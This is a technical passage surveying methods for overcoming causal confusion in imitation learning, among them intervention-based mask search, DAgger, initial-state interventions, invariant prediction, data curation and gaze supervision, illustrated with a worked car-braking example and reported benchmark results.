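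Testing inputs one at a time can miss a policy's dependence on redundant inputs. Suppose the car has two dashboard lights that always agree, and a policy brakes if either is on. Removing either bulb alone changes none of its actions, so the policy seems to use neither light. Removing both stops it from braking altogether. Switching on one bulb when both are dark would also expose the dependence. But that test would miss a policy that brakes only when both lights are on, because one lit bulb wouldn't make it brake. Removing one bulb when both are lit would expose that policy's dependence. A thorough test therefore changes inputs in both directions and in combination. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, there are 190 pairs to try and over a million complete combinations.

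Editing an image to change one variable can leave part of that variable intact or change other things too. The dashboard light might reflect in the windscreen, so painting over the bulb would leave part of the signal in place. Atrey and colleagues use the term "fat-hand" for interventions that unintentionally change other relevant things. For example, moving the camera changes what the image indicates about the task, but it also changes where every object appears and how large it looks. A robot that then fails may have misjudged distances rather than chosen the wrong task. Counting how often it attempts the wrong task helps distinguish these causes.

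A policy that passes a test may still fail under changes nobody tried. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that, in a simple scene, π0.5 refused to pick up a red block in place of a red apple in 85% of trials. On a cluttered desk with an unfamiliar layout, it and the other models often grabbed the wrong things, such as a computer mouse when the task was to clear away rubbish. SmolVLA never followed the cup's colour in 40 swapped trials on the real robot, but with the towel added, it followed the combined cue in 11 of 40. Even for colour alone, if the trials were independent, no failures in 40 would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 7% at the 95% level.

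## Finding the expert's causes by intervention

Editing a trained policy's inputs shows what the policy depends on, but not what caused the expert's actions. Removing the misleading inputs requires finding those causes, and the demonstrations are the easiest place to look.

### Why passive causal discovery fails

The PC algorithm, a widely used method of causal discovery, deletes the arrow between two variables if it finds them independent given some of the others. De Haan and colleagues found that on MountainCar this rule would delete the real causes along with the added previous action, because each of these variables shares almost no information with the expert's action once the past is known.

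The estimates behind this result are rough. The previous action adds no information once we already know it, so its true value is zero, but its estimate of 0.027 bits was the largest of the three.

The past fully determines the real causes, which makes them look redundant and violates the faithfulness assumption that the algorithm needs. De Haan and colleagues expect this to be common. For example, the past fully determines a goal that stays the same throughout a run, and the frame of the car in a driver's-eye view.

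The test can work where the world is less predictable. Suppose the dashboard car's log included the hazard. The hazard and the expert's braking share 0.72 bits of information, and 0.19 bits remain once we know the past, because hazards come and go at random. The light shares 0.53 bits with the braking but none once we know the past, because it only repeats the last action. The test would keep the hazard and discard the light. If the hazard were a crossing signal whose countdown appeared in the log, the test would discard both the signal and the light.

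### One network for every set of causes

De Haan and colleagues therefore use information that the demonstrations lack, which they get either by querying the expert or by running rollouts. They first train a single network that can act on any subset of the inputs.

Let G be a list of n zeros and ones, one for each input, where a 1 means that the input causes the expert's action. Each such list, or mask, stands for one candidate causal graph, so there are 2ⁿ of them. The network computes

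π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists element by element and the square brackets join two lists into one. Inputs with a 0 in the mask become 0. The network also receives the mask, so it can distinguish a light that is off from a light that the mask hides. During training, a coin toss for each input decides whether the network sees it, and the network learns to predict the expert's action from whatever remains. One set of weights then stands in for 2ⁿ separately trained policies.

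The second stage searches for the best mask. Trying all of them is impossible for the Atari games, where the researchers compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers, because 30 inputs already give over a billion masks. Instead they give each input a weight wᵢ and assume that a mask's quality is roughly the sum of the weights of the inputs it includes. The search repeats three steps:

1. Draw a mask with probability proportional to exp(w · G), so that inputs with higher weights are more likely to be in it.
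2. Measure how well the policy with that mask does.
3. Refit the weights to all the results so far by linear regression.

The final mask includes every input with a positive weight.

In an example with three inputs, the car has a camera and two dashboard lights that always agree. If a rollout starts with the lights off, any policy whose mask includes a light never brakes. The policy with the empty mask never brakes either, because the expert brakes at only 20% of steps. Seven of the eight masks therefore give policies that are right at 80% of steps, while the camera-only mask gives one that is right at 95%. If we try each mask once, an input's regression weight is the average result with that input minus the average without it.

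| Input | Average with it | Average without it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 83.75% | 80% | +3.75 |
| First light | 80% | 83.75% | −3.75 |
| Second light | 80% | 83.75% | −3.75 |

The search would choose the camera alone. With these weights, the next mask includes the camera with probability 97.7% and each light with probability 2.3%, so about 93% of further draws would give the right mask. Someone who started with all three inputs and removed one at a time would see no improvement, because either light is enough to keep the car from braking.

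The signal weakens quickly as the car gains redundant inputs. With ten lights that always turn on and off together, only one mask in 2,048 works, and the camera's weight drops to about 0.015. A search of a few dozen episodes would probably not draw the right mask.

### Which version intervenes on the state

De Haan and colleagues describe two ways to measure a mask's quality and call both intervention. In the first, they run policies with random masks, pick the states where those policies disagree most, and ask the expert what to do there. A mask scores well if its policy agrees with the expert's answers.

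In the car example, the policies disagree when the camera reports a hazard and the lights are off. When the car never brakes, a hazard is present at 82.6% of such steps, so the expert usually answers "brake", and only the camera-only policy gives the same answer. The learner's driving has broken the link between hazards and lights, and the expert's answers show how the expert responds to the new combinations. This tests what causes the expert's action, although nobody sets the lights directly.

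The second version runs the policy π_G and records the total reward for the episode, without consulting the expert. The intervention, do(π_G), replaces the driver, and the search then keeps whichever inputs help the policy earn reward, which need not be the expert's causes. For example, the search chooses the camera reading, though it never made the expert brake. Conversely, if an expert always slowed down on seeing a police car but the reward didn't depend on this, the search could drop the police car, because keeping it as an input wouldn't increase the reward. The search's result may be fine for someone who wants a good driver, but it isn't evidence about why the expert acted.

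De Haan and colleagues recommend the reward version when putting a human driver in dangerous situations is unacceptable. But the candidate policies still have to drive, and in the example above seven of the eight never brake. In practice, this version needs a simulator or an empty test track, and a way to score each run.

### Results of the search

On MountainCar and Hopper, the reward version found the true causes. Within tens of episodes, its reward approached that of a policy trained without the previous action. On the Atari games, it matched the equivalent policy in Pong and UpNDown and improved on ordinary cloning in Enduro. All the policies in these comparisons received the compressed images, and the compression itself lowered reward somewhat.

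For Pong, the researchers also checked what the search had discarded by changing the numbers it had labelled as nuisances and reconstructing the image. The ball and paddles stayed in place, but the digit showing the previous action changed or became unreadable.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a second network to distinguish the policy's runs from the expert's, and rewards the policy for runs that the second network can't tell apart from the expert's. On Hopper, GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes to match the search. Adding the previous action did not significantly affect its progress, probably because the policy acts throughout training, so a policy that kept repeating its previous action would produce runs that look nothing like the expert's. On the Atari games, GAIL never did better than chance.

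Querying the expert worked less well than using rewards. On MountainCar and Hopper, a few queries were enough to find the correct causes but closed only part of the gap in reward. On the Atari games, querying didn't help. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward, because many disagreements are harmless but a few at critical moments can lose a game.

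The search also needs inputs that each represent a separate factor. To test this, the researchers applied a fixed random rotation to MountainCar's three inputs, which turned each input into a mixture of position, speed and previous action. (Rewards in this task are negative, and closer to zero is better.)

| Search | Separate inputs | Mixed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 episodes with reward | −137 | −145 |
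| 20 expert queries | −140 | −165 |

Mixing doesn't destroy information, because a network that receives all three inputs can undo the rotation. But a mask can only keep or drop a whole mixture. If the car's two inputs were camera + light and camera − light, no mask could keep the camera and remove the light. De Haan and colleagues call the losses significant, though the table doesn't show how much the results varied between runs.

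### DAgger

Expert answers can also serve as training data instead of a way to choose between masks. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced the standard algorithm for this, DAgger. In the notation of *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018), the behaviour in round t is a mixture of the expert π* and the current learner π̂ₜ:

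πₜ = βₜ π* + (1 − βₜ) π̂ₜ

The expert labels every state this mixture reaches with the action it would take there. The learner then trains on these states together with all the earlier ones.

Suppose the first clone drives the original car, which has a camera and one light, on its own for as many steps as the demonstrations contain. It never brakes, and the expert labels every hazard step "brake". The table shows the steps at which the camera shows a hazard and the light is off. The first two columns of figures are percentages of the steps in one dataset.

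| Source of the steps | Expert brakes | Expert does not brake | Share with braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 1.52 | 3.92 | 27.9% |
| First DAgger round | 19.00 | 4.00 | 82.6% |
| Both together | 20.52 | 7.92 | 72.2% |

After one round, the learner brakes whenever the camera reports a hazard, and it is right at 95% of steps. Its own driving produced many steps with a hazard and no light, and the labels on those steps were enough to teach it this rule without anyone having to identify the light as an effect of braking.

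Further rounds can undo the improvement, because the hazard is still missing from the inputs. When the retrained policy drives, a dark light is again a sign that the road was clear a moment ago, and the expert brakes at only 38.3% of the steps in the table's category. After nine more rounds, the pooled share falls just below 50%, and the policy stops braking until another round corrects it. The cycle wouldn't occur if the inputs showed every hazard clearly, because the expert's labels would then depend only on those inputs.

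Ross and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, DAgger must find a policy that performs well on the observations it encounters when it acts. Not every round necessarily produces such a policy, so someone still has to test the policies and choose one. They tried DAgger on steering in the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a human expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planning program as the expert. It did better than earlier methods on both.

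DAgger's drawback is the number of labels it needs. In de Haan and colleagues' tests with the previous action as an input, DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach rewards similar to those of their expert-query search. Their search needs fewer because its candidate policies are already trained, and the expert's answers are used only to choose between them. DAgger has to learn the right behaviour from the answers, but it doesn't need inputs that separate into causes and nuisances.

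### Choosing how each run starts

An experimenter usually can't change an observation during a run but can often choose the starting conditions. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary the starting conditions to find nuisance variables without querying the expert further or measuring rewards.

They draw each run's initial state at random, from a distribution that covers every possible state, and record what the expert does. For each factor in the first observation, they then look for a state variable that is statistically dependent on both that factor and one of the expert's next few actions. If they find one, the factor might be a cause, so they let the policy use it. Otherwise, they mask the factor throughout training.

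For the car, a coin toss could decide whether a dummy pedestrian stands in the road at the start. The expert's first action and the camera reading both depend on the toss, so the method keeps the camera. The light at the first step depends on what happened before the run and not on the toss, so the method masks it. Cloning then gives the camera-only policy.

Without the coin toss, the test could also go wrong at the first step. If the recordings began in the middle of traffic, a car that was already braking for a hazard would start with its light on. The light would then be correlated with the hazard, so the method would keep the light. Setting the initial state removes the arrows into it, so the light and the hazard are no longer correlated at the start.

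The main theorem of Pfrommer and colleagues guarantees that, with unlimited runs, the method almost surely never masks an input that causes the expert's action. A second theorem shows that if the test would find a correct mask without setting the initial state, it will also find it when the initial state is set. They also describe a class of systems in which the test finds the right mask only if the initial state is chosen. These results don't guarantee that every input the method keeps is a cause, and in the car example the method keeps the camera input.

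The proofs need several assumptions:

- The causal graph is the same at every step, so what holds at the first step holds later.
- The expert responds only to observations that reflect the underlying state.
- The expert responds within a known number of steps.
- The system is faithful to its graph before anyone intervenes, and its probabilities vary smoothly.

The experimenters must also know the initial state's variables and have observations that separate into distinct factors. The order of events within a step matters too. If the brake light came on immediately and the camera took its first picture just after the expert pressed the pedal, the light would depend on the coin toss through the expert's reaction, and the test would keep the light as a cause.

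Pfrommer and colleagues tested the method on two simple simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and moving a two-jointed arm to a target. They added the previous action to each image, as a coloured square for the cart and as the position of a red dot for the arm. In both tasks, the masked policy did much better than ordinary cloning and came close to a policy trained on images with the indicator painted over by hand. They attribute the remaining gap in the arm task to imperfect separation of the factors.

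### A search over 153,600 features

Camera images of a cluttered table are much harder to separate into factors. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* that this separation is unnecessary. Their method, Causal-ACT, applies the reward-guided search directly to the features of a standard image network inside a robot policy called the Action Chunking Transformer (ACT).

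Their proof shows that the expert's action remains a well-defined function of its parents even if the observed features influence one another. It doesn't show that a mask can isolate those parents when a single feature mixes a cause with a nuisance variable, the difficulty the rotation exposed on MountainCar.

In their simulated task, one robot arm picks up a red cube and passes it to the other. Six irrelevant cubes lay in fixed positions during training. When the researchers removed them for the test, ACT's success rate fell from 89% to 23%. Causal-ACT scored 96% with the extra cubes, and the table shows its results without them, averaged over three training runs with 50 test episodes each.

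| Policy | Success without the extra cubes |
|---|---|
| ACT | 23% |
| Causal-ACT with a random mask | 48% |
| Causal-ACT with the mask from the search | 82% |
| Causal-ACT with every feature switched on | 2% |
| ACT trained with 1 to 6 varied extra cubes, depending on the mix | 34% to 91% |

(The paper's text gives 88% for Causal-ACT, but in its results table that is the rate at which the robot touched the cube.)

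A random mask more than doubled ACT's success, so a good part of the benefit came from training with masks. The search added another 34 percentage points, but it can hardly have identified the expert's causes. It used 50 rounds of trial and error to choose a mask over 512 × 15 × 20 = 153,600 features, which is too few to determine a weight for each feature. The 2% success rate with every feature switched on is also less informative than it looks, because the random masks in training switched on only about half the features, and the network had never received anything like the full set.

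Chen and colleagues don't specify whether the extra cubes were present during the search. If they were, a policy relying on them would still have succeeded, so the rewards would have provided little evidence for dropping them. If they were absent, the search had access to the test scene, but ACT did not. A fairer comparison would let ACT use the same number of episodes in the new scene, for example to choose between several trained versions.

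### Learning to experiment from recordings

Recordings may contain experiments as well as ordinary behaviour. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that an agent can learn from imitation alone how to experiment, provided that it can run its own experiments once deployed.

In their simplest test, each episode has five variables, A to E, connected by a new random causal graph. The expert first sets each variable in turn and observes the effects. It then receives a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chooses the best intervention. The researchers trained an agent by behavioural cloning on these episodes but left out every graph in which D affects E, even indirectly. They then tested it on graphs in which D has the strongest influence on E.

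The agent earned nearly the best possible reward. Its choices matched the optimal action more often than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever intervention had produced the highest value or following the correlations. In a version with ten variables, five of them relevant in any episode, it also learned to experiment on just the relevant ones, including combinations it had never seen in training. This no longer worked when the agent could only observe at test time.

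The result is compatible with the failures of cloned drivers because the expert here experiments in a set order, then chooses an action based on results that the agent can also see. In the game with a prize and a frog, the expert knew where the prize was from the start. If the expert began each round by looking into both boxes, a clone could copy the looking and then open the one with the prize. Lampinen and colleagues present their work as complementary to that of Ortega and colleagues, who studied experts with hidden knowledge.

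The agent learns to discover causes in its environment, not the reasons for the expert's actions. Suppose the expert driver tapped the brake on an empty road at the start of every trip and watched the light come on. A clone might copy the tap. But the expert's later braking wouldn't depend on the result, so imitating the expert wouldn't require the clone to use it, and the clone could still rely on the light to decide when to brake.

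Explanations can help identify the cause when the expert's actions leave it ambiguous. In another of Lampinen and colleagues' tasks, the object that earned a reward differed from the others in colour, shape and texture, so the demonstrations couldn't show which difference mattered. Agents that also learned to predict an explanation about shape later chose by shape when the three features were split across different objects. The researchers also gave Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, four worked examples of experiments. It could apply the experimental strategy to a feature that had never been relevant in the examples, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

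Lampinen and colleagues don't claim that passive learning is as good as active learning, and their causal graphs were small. Later tests have given newer language models more freedom to choose their own experiments, but these tests are less direct checks of the original claim because the models have usually had further training in which they act and receive feedback.

In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026), people and language models placed objects on a machine to work out which two of four objects operated it, and whether it needed both or just one. Under the harder rule, where the machine needed both, 69% of people who chose their own tests identified the objects, compared with 45% of those who watched someone else's tests. The table counts those who chose their own tests and got both the objects and the rule right.

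| | Machine needs both objects | Machine needs either object |
|---|---|---|
| People | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

Samiei and colleagues conclude that language models don't consistently benefit from choosing their own tests and lag behind the best human explorers on the harder rule. The second comparison is unfair because the "top" humans are by definition those with perfect answers. GPT-5 scored 92% on the harder rule, well above the 67% for people in general.

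*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder task that scores predictions and causal graphs separately. A language model studies measurements of an imaginary crystal, changes some of its properties, and then predicts the frequency of a second crystal governed by the same equations. With four variables, GPT-5-mini predicted correctly in 48% of episodes when it chose its own interventions. When it was given a ready-made series of good interventions, it was correct in 90%, but its causal graph was less accurate. With six variables, GPT-5.2 predicted correctly in 92% of episodes from observations alone, but its graph scored only 0.47 out of 1. When it could also intervene, its prediction accuracy fell to 80% and its graph score rose to 0.80.

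Failed runs usually ended with equations that contradicted the model's own data. Running out of experiments was not the main problem, since both successful and failed runs left about half of the allowed interventions unused. When Yang and colleagues added a step in which GPT-5-mini checked its equations against its data before answering, its accuracy with four variables rose from 48% to 60%.

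## Using varied data and human guidance

Someone who can't experiment on the car or question the expert can still compare recordings made under different conditions. The expert's rule stays the same across them, while the action's relation to a correlate usually changes. Several methods use this invariance to tell causes from correlates. Other methods rely on people to supply information the recordings lack.

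### A second traffic setting

Suppose half of the car's recordings come from a second town, where hazards appear more often but leave sooner. The expert, camera and wiring are the same.

| | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a hazard appears on a clear road | 0.02 | 0.125 |
| Chance that a hazard leaves | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| Share of steps with a hazard | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| P(brake given a hazard) | 1 | 1 |
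| P(brake given that the camera reports a hazard) | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| P(brake given that the light is on) | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| P(brake given that the light is off) | 0.02 | 0.125 |

A hazard in the second town lasts two steps on average, so the light, which repeats the previous action, is a poor predictor of the current action. The relation between the camera reading and braking stays the same only because hazards are equally frequent in both towns.

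Even ordinary cloning benefits from mixing data from the two towns. The failure in the first town came from steps where the camera reports a hazard but the light is off. The expert brakes at only 27.9% of these steps in the first town, but at 73.1% in the second and 59.8% in the pooled data. A policy cloned from the pooled data therefore brakes whenever the camera reports a hazard, and it is right at 95% of steps in either town. But the second town must supply more than two sevenths of the data (about 29%), or the cloned policy still never brakes when the light is off.

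### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turn the principle into a procedure for finding causes. For a target Y and a list of candidate inputs X, it has three steps:

1. Take every subset S of the inputs, including the empty one.
2. Test whether one model predicts Y from S in all settings. In the linear case the model is Y = μ + Xγ + ε, where γ is zero outside S. The coefficients and the distribution of the noise ε must be the same in every setting, and the noise must be independent of the inputs in S.
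3. Report only the inputs that belong to every subset that passes.

The last step protects against false discoveries. The true set of direct causes passes with a high probability that the analyst chooses, such as 95%. Whenever it passes, any input in every passing subset must be a direct cause. The procedure doesn't assume faithfulness, and the analyst doesn't have to know what differed between the settings.

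Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with data from experiments in which other researchers had switched off individual genes. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied much more in the experimental data than in the ordinary data, so the empty set failed. Given the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant, so the set containing only that gene passed.

The car example shows how cautious the procedure is. Suppose the log includes the hazard, the camera reading and the light. The light fails the test, both alone and with the camera reading. The hazard passes, but so does the camera reading alone. The empty set also passes, because the expert brakes at 20% of steps in both towns. No input belongs to every passing subset, so the procedure reports no causes.

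Data from a third town, with hazards at half of all steps, would leave only subsets that contain the hazard. The expert brakes more often there, which rules out the empty set, and P(brake given a hazard report) rises to 0.95, which rules out the camera reading alone. If the log left out the hazard, no subset would pass. The analyst would then know that something was missing, but would also have rejected the camera reading, which is a good enough input for driving.

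Two of the assumptions are hard to meet in imitation learning. The settings must not change the target's own mechanism, so recordings from drivers with different habits can't serve as different settings. The samples within a setting must also be independent, but successive steps of one drive depend on each other. Using only steps that are far apart would help. The comparison also can't expose a correlate that behaves the same way in every setting. If the recordings come from two towns that both have the first town's traffic, the light passes the test as easily as the hazard does.

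*Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016) adds that analysts can rarely check the output of causal discovery on the data at hand. An imitation policy is easier to check, because someone can run it and see how it drives.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Testing every subset makes no sense for camera images, because no single pixel causes the expert to brake. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, learn the features and the invariance together. They look for features Φ and a predictor w that solve

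minimise Σ Lᵉ(w ∘ Φ) over the settings e, where w must be the best possible predictor from Φ in every setting separately

A network that used the light would violate the condition, because the best prediction from the light differs between the two towns. The condition requires solving one optimisation inside another, so in practice they use an approximation called IRMv1. It fixes w at the number 1 and penalises any setting in which a slightly different number would do better:

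minimise Σ [ Lᵉ(Φ) + λ (slope of Lᵉ(wΦ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

Here Φ itself outputs the prediction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty works in the car example when the light is the only input. Under squared error, only two predictors have zero penalty in both towns. One always predicts 0 and the other always predicts 0.20, so neither uses the light. Adding the camera as an input makes the method fail, because the network then has four outputs to set, one for each combination of camera and light, while the penalty imposes only one condition per town. Many solutions satisfy both conditions, including one that still uses the light.

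| Camera reports a hazard | Light | Ordinary cloning on both towns | Camera only | A solution with no penalty that uses the light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | on | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| yes | off | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| no | on | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| no | off | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The solution in the last column has a total squared error of 0.076 over the two towns, against 0.086 for the camera alone. IRMv1 therefore prefers it however large λ is, even though it reacts to the light more strongly than ordinary cloning does when the camera shows a clear road. (No harm follows here if the policy brakes whenever its output exceeds 0.5, because it then follows the camera.)

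Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, identified this gap between IRMv1 and the full objective. They show that IRMv1 can miss the invariant solution on very simple problems, even with unlimited data, and can then do worse in a new setting than ordinary training. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study a model with several spurious features. In the linear case, IRM needs more settings than there are spurious features. In the nonlinear case, it can fail badly unless the new data resemble the training data, a requirement it was meant to remove.

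The evidence that the method works in practice is also weak. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), written by two of the method's inventors, compared it with many rivals on image classification. Carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as any of the methods tested.

Ovinnikov and Buhmann apply the IRMv1 penalty to imitation. They add it to the GAIL network that distinguishes the policy's runs from the expert's, so that this network doesn't reward the policy for irrelevant details. The different settings come from varied experts or from runs by earlier versions of the policy. With the penalty, reward rose from 2,163 to 4,291 on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, where the expert earned 4,304. On HalfCheetah it rose from 942 to 2,353, still far below the expert's 9,019.

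The gain may not have come from removing spurious correlations. Nobody had added a known correlate to these tasks, and a different penalty with no causal motivation also raised reward, to 3,292 on Ant and 1,983 on HalfCheetah. Both penalties may keep the second network from becoming overconfident. Ovinnikov and Buhmann's table shows mixed results on a simple navigation task, although they report a consistent benefit. When the second network received two updates per round, GAIL did better without the penalty than with any of the four strengths they tried.

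### Whether robustness requires a causal model

Invariance methods use causes to make robust predictions. Conversely, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent with low regret under a wide enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. Regret is the amount by which an agent's expected reward falls short of the best achievable. As regret approaches zero, the learned model approaches the true one.

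The proof works by recovering the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a driving agent's inputs are switched off, it earns the same reward for every correct decision, and it knows that hazards are normally present at 20% of steps. We tell it that someone will place a hazard in the road at a randomly chosen share m of steps. The chance of a hazard is now m + (1 − m) × 0.2, and braking becomes the best decision when this passes one half, at m = 0.375. An observer who sees the agent switch at 0.375 can solve for the normal hazard rate and get 20%. Other announced changes reveal other probabilities in the same way. An agent with a little regret switches slightly too early or too late, so the recovered model is slightly inaccurate.

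The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The agent's action does not affect the variables that determine which action is best. This holds in the constructed car but not on a real road, where braking changes what happens next.
- The best action differs between shifts, so no fixed rule is best everywhere.
- The agent knows which shift has occurred.
- The shifts include interventions on every variable that matters to the reward.

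(It also excludes a set of exceptional parameter values of measure zero, much like the exact cancellations that violate faithfulness.)

The third assumption limits how far the result applies to cloned policies, because nobody informs them of a change. The result also concerns what an observer could infer from the agent's choices under all the shifts, and the agent need not store anything that looks like a graph. A policy can keep working after a few changes without satisfying the theorem's conditions. For example, the camera-only policy contains no model of the driver or the bulb, but it still works when the driver changes or the bulb burns out. It fails in heavy fog.

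### Collecting more varied demonstrations

A robotics laboratory has more control over what it records than over its shifts. Xing and colleagues measured how varied the images and instructions are in 27 parts of the Open X-Embodiment collection. Every part, even DROID, which was designed to be diverse, was far less varied than the datasets used to train vision models. The parts also hardly overlapped. This affected three policies trained on the collection. When told in simulation to put a spoon on a towel, they reached for a can of coke instead, which was a task from a different part of the collection.

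Their formula for non-overlapping datasets suggested adding variety within each one. They also derive an upper limit on the normalised mutual information for datasets that overlap. The normalised mutual information was 0.5 in the earlier example, where each of two datasets had two viewpoints and two instructions of its own. If the datasets share one viewpoint, it drops to 0.29, below their upper limit of 0.43. If they share both viewpoints, it drops to zero, even though they still have no instruction in common.

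Two laboratories could remove this shortcut by agreeing on camera positions, without recording each other's tasks. Xing and colleagues recommend that datasets overlap in the most important factors and that all factors vary independently within each dataset. Where new recordings are impractical, they suggest editing existing ones to make them more varied.

This approach depends on the people who collect the data knowing what to vary. Adding more episodes doesn't help if the viewpoint still determines the task in all of them.

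### Removing harmful demonstrations

A dataset may already contain the necessary counterexamples, but too few of them. Suppose 80% of the car's recordings come from the first town and 20% from the second. The cloned policy then never brakes once the light is off. Discarding half of the first town's recordings improves the policy, even though it leaves less data. The second town's share rises to a third, above the threshold of two sevenths, and the policy brakes again.

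Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, look for such recordings automatically. They run the trained policy and score each run as 1 for success or −1 for failure. They then estimate how much each demonstration contributed to the actions in those runs:

influence of a demonstration = average over runs of (score / run length) × Σ (effect of each demonstrated step on the probability of each action in the run)

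The effect of a step is the estimated change in that probability if the step had counted slightly more in training. The researchers approximate this change from the network's gradients, without retraining. They give low scores to demonstrations that mostly supported the actions in failed runs, then remove those demonstrations and train again.

They tested this on the bookshelf task, where a white background often triggered the wrong pull. The method singled out horizontal pulls in front of the white background, and success rose from 44% to 84% (11 to 21 of 25 trials).

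Two alternatives did badly on the same task. One trained a classifier to tell failed runs from successful ones. It seems to have treated the stacked book as the cause of failure, though the book was only present when the robot failed and wasn't the reason for its choice. The other kept the demonstrations that looked most consistent, which were the harmful horizontal pulls, because these vary less than vertical ones.

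In another task, the robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. Demonstrators slid the bin in two thirds of the demonstrations and lifted it in the rest. Agia and colleagues then changed the bin's weight distribution so that sliding no longer worked. The original policy failed every time, and the retrained ones succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials. CUPID doesn't need successful runs, because it can identify the demonstrations that led to a failure from the failure alone.

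CUPID needs runs in the conditions where the shortcut fails, which ordinary cloning does not use. Someone must also decide how many demonstrations to remove. The method scores each demonstration separately, but removing several together may have a different effect. On large datasets, computing the scores takes about as much computation as training the policy. Above all, CUPID can only change the proportions of what is already in the data. In the bookshelf data, each motion was more common with one background but also appeared with the other. If every horizontal pull had had a white background and every vertical pull a dark one, no selection of demonstrations would have separated motion from background.

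### Creating the missing variation

If the recordings contain no variation, designers can sometimes add it by editing them. In the car example, they could repaint the dashboard light in each frame according to a coin toss and leave the expert's action unchanged. The light would then carry no information about braking, and cloning would ignore it. This is safe only because the light doesn't cause the braking. Repainting the pedestrians at random would remove the link between braking and its real cause, so cloning would ignore the pedestrians too.

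*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea with a method called DILL. The method alters short robot videos by changing the viewpoint, background, camera properties or image quality. One network learns to give the same code to a clip before and after such a change. A second network learns to give the same code to different clips that received the same change. A penalty keeps the two codes from overlapping.

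The robot policy then learns to predict the first network's code for the next few moments and chooses its actions partly from that prediction. The code should describe how the task will develop but not how the scene looks.

They tested this in a simulation where each group of tasks appeared only from one side in training and from the other in the test. Plain cloning never completed the commanded task, and in 73% of trials it carried out a task associated with the viewpoint. DILL completed the commanded task in 58% of trials and carried out a task associated with the viewpoint in 5%. Predicting a future code that still contained the viewpoint led to no successes, and the policy carried out a task associated with the viewpoint in 65% of trials.

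The headline result comes from LIBERO-Plus, a version of the LIBERO tasks with altered scenes. The average covers its four kinds of visual change.

| Policy | Unaltered scenes | Camera | Lighting | Background | Noise | Average of the four changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.3% | 10.4% | 76.8% | 93.6% | 49.9% | 57.7% |
| Cloning with DILL's altered videos | 82.0% | 39.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 6.3% | 38.2% |
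| DILL | 81.6% | 68.4% | 69.4% | 70.0% | 68.7% | 69.1% |

DILL has the highest average, but OpenVLA-OFT does better on unaltered scenes and under changes of lighting and background. DILL's lead comes from its results under camera changes and noise, and it had trained on both kinds of change. Exposure alone doesn't explain the lead, because the policy in the second row had trained on the same altered videos and has a lower average.

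With DILL, a real robot followed commands under misleading viewpoints 80.2% of the time, up from 29.7%. A variant that used the code for the present scene instead of the future reached 83.3%, and neither method followed the shortcut. Removing the viewpoint from the code therefore seems to be what prevents the shortcut, while predicting the future adds at most some general robustness.

Kim and colleagues point out that DILL covers only visual changes that someone has defined in advance. It can handle a viewpoint that never varies within a task, because the edited videos vary it, but it can't handle a bowl that always stands beside the cup unless someone also edits the bowl's position. They add that a background may be irrelevant in one task and important in another, so removing it everywhere can lower performance.

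### Recording where the expert looks

People can also indicate which parts of a scene matter. An expert driver watches the road, not the brake light, so a record of the driver's gaze distinguishes the two even if they are perfectly correlated across the frames.

*GABRIL* uses an eye tracker during the demonstrations. For each frame, the researchers make a map that is bright where the expert looked, with fainter spots for the moments just before and after. They also compute a map of how active the network's image features are in each part of the frame. Training then minimises

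cloning loss + λ × (average squared difference between the two maps)

The policy needs no eye tracker once it is trained.

The supporting argument assumes that the expert's gaze depends only on the causes of the action, not on the confounders. It also assumes that the gaze map contains everything the policy uses. This can't be true of a useful policy, since two identical gaze maps may require different actions. The researchers acknowledge both problems and treat the argument as motivation.

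They recorded 1,160 minutes of play on 15 Atari games. Like de Haan and colleagues, they also made a version of each game that displayed the previous action. Using gaze data raised the score by an average of 13.0% over plain cloning in the ordinary games and 27.1% in the altered ones. The 179% in the abstract compares this gain with the gains of other methods. In two games where they tried it, having gaze records for only a fifth of the data still gave reasonable results. In a driving simulator, gaze data improved the driving score by about 8%.

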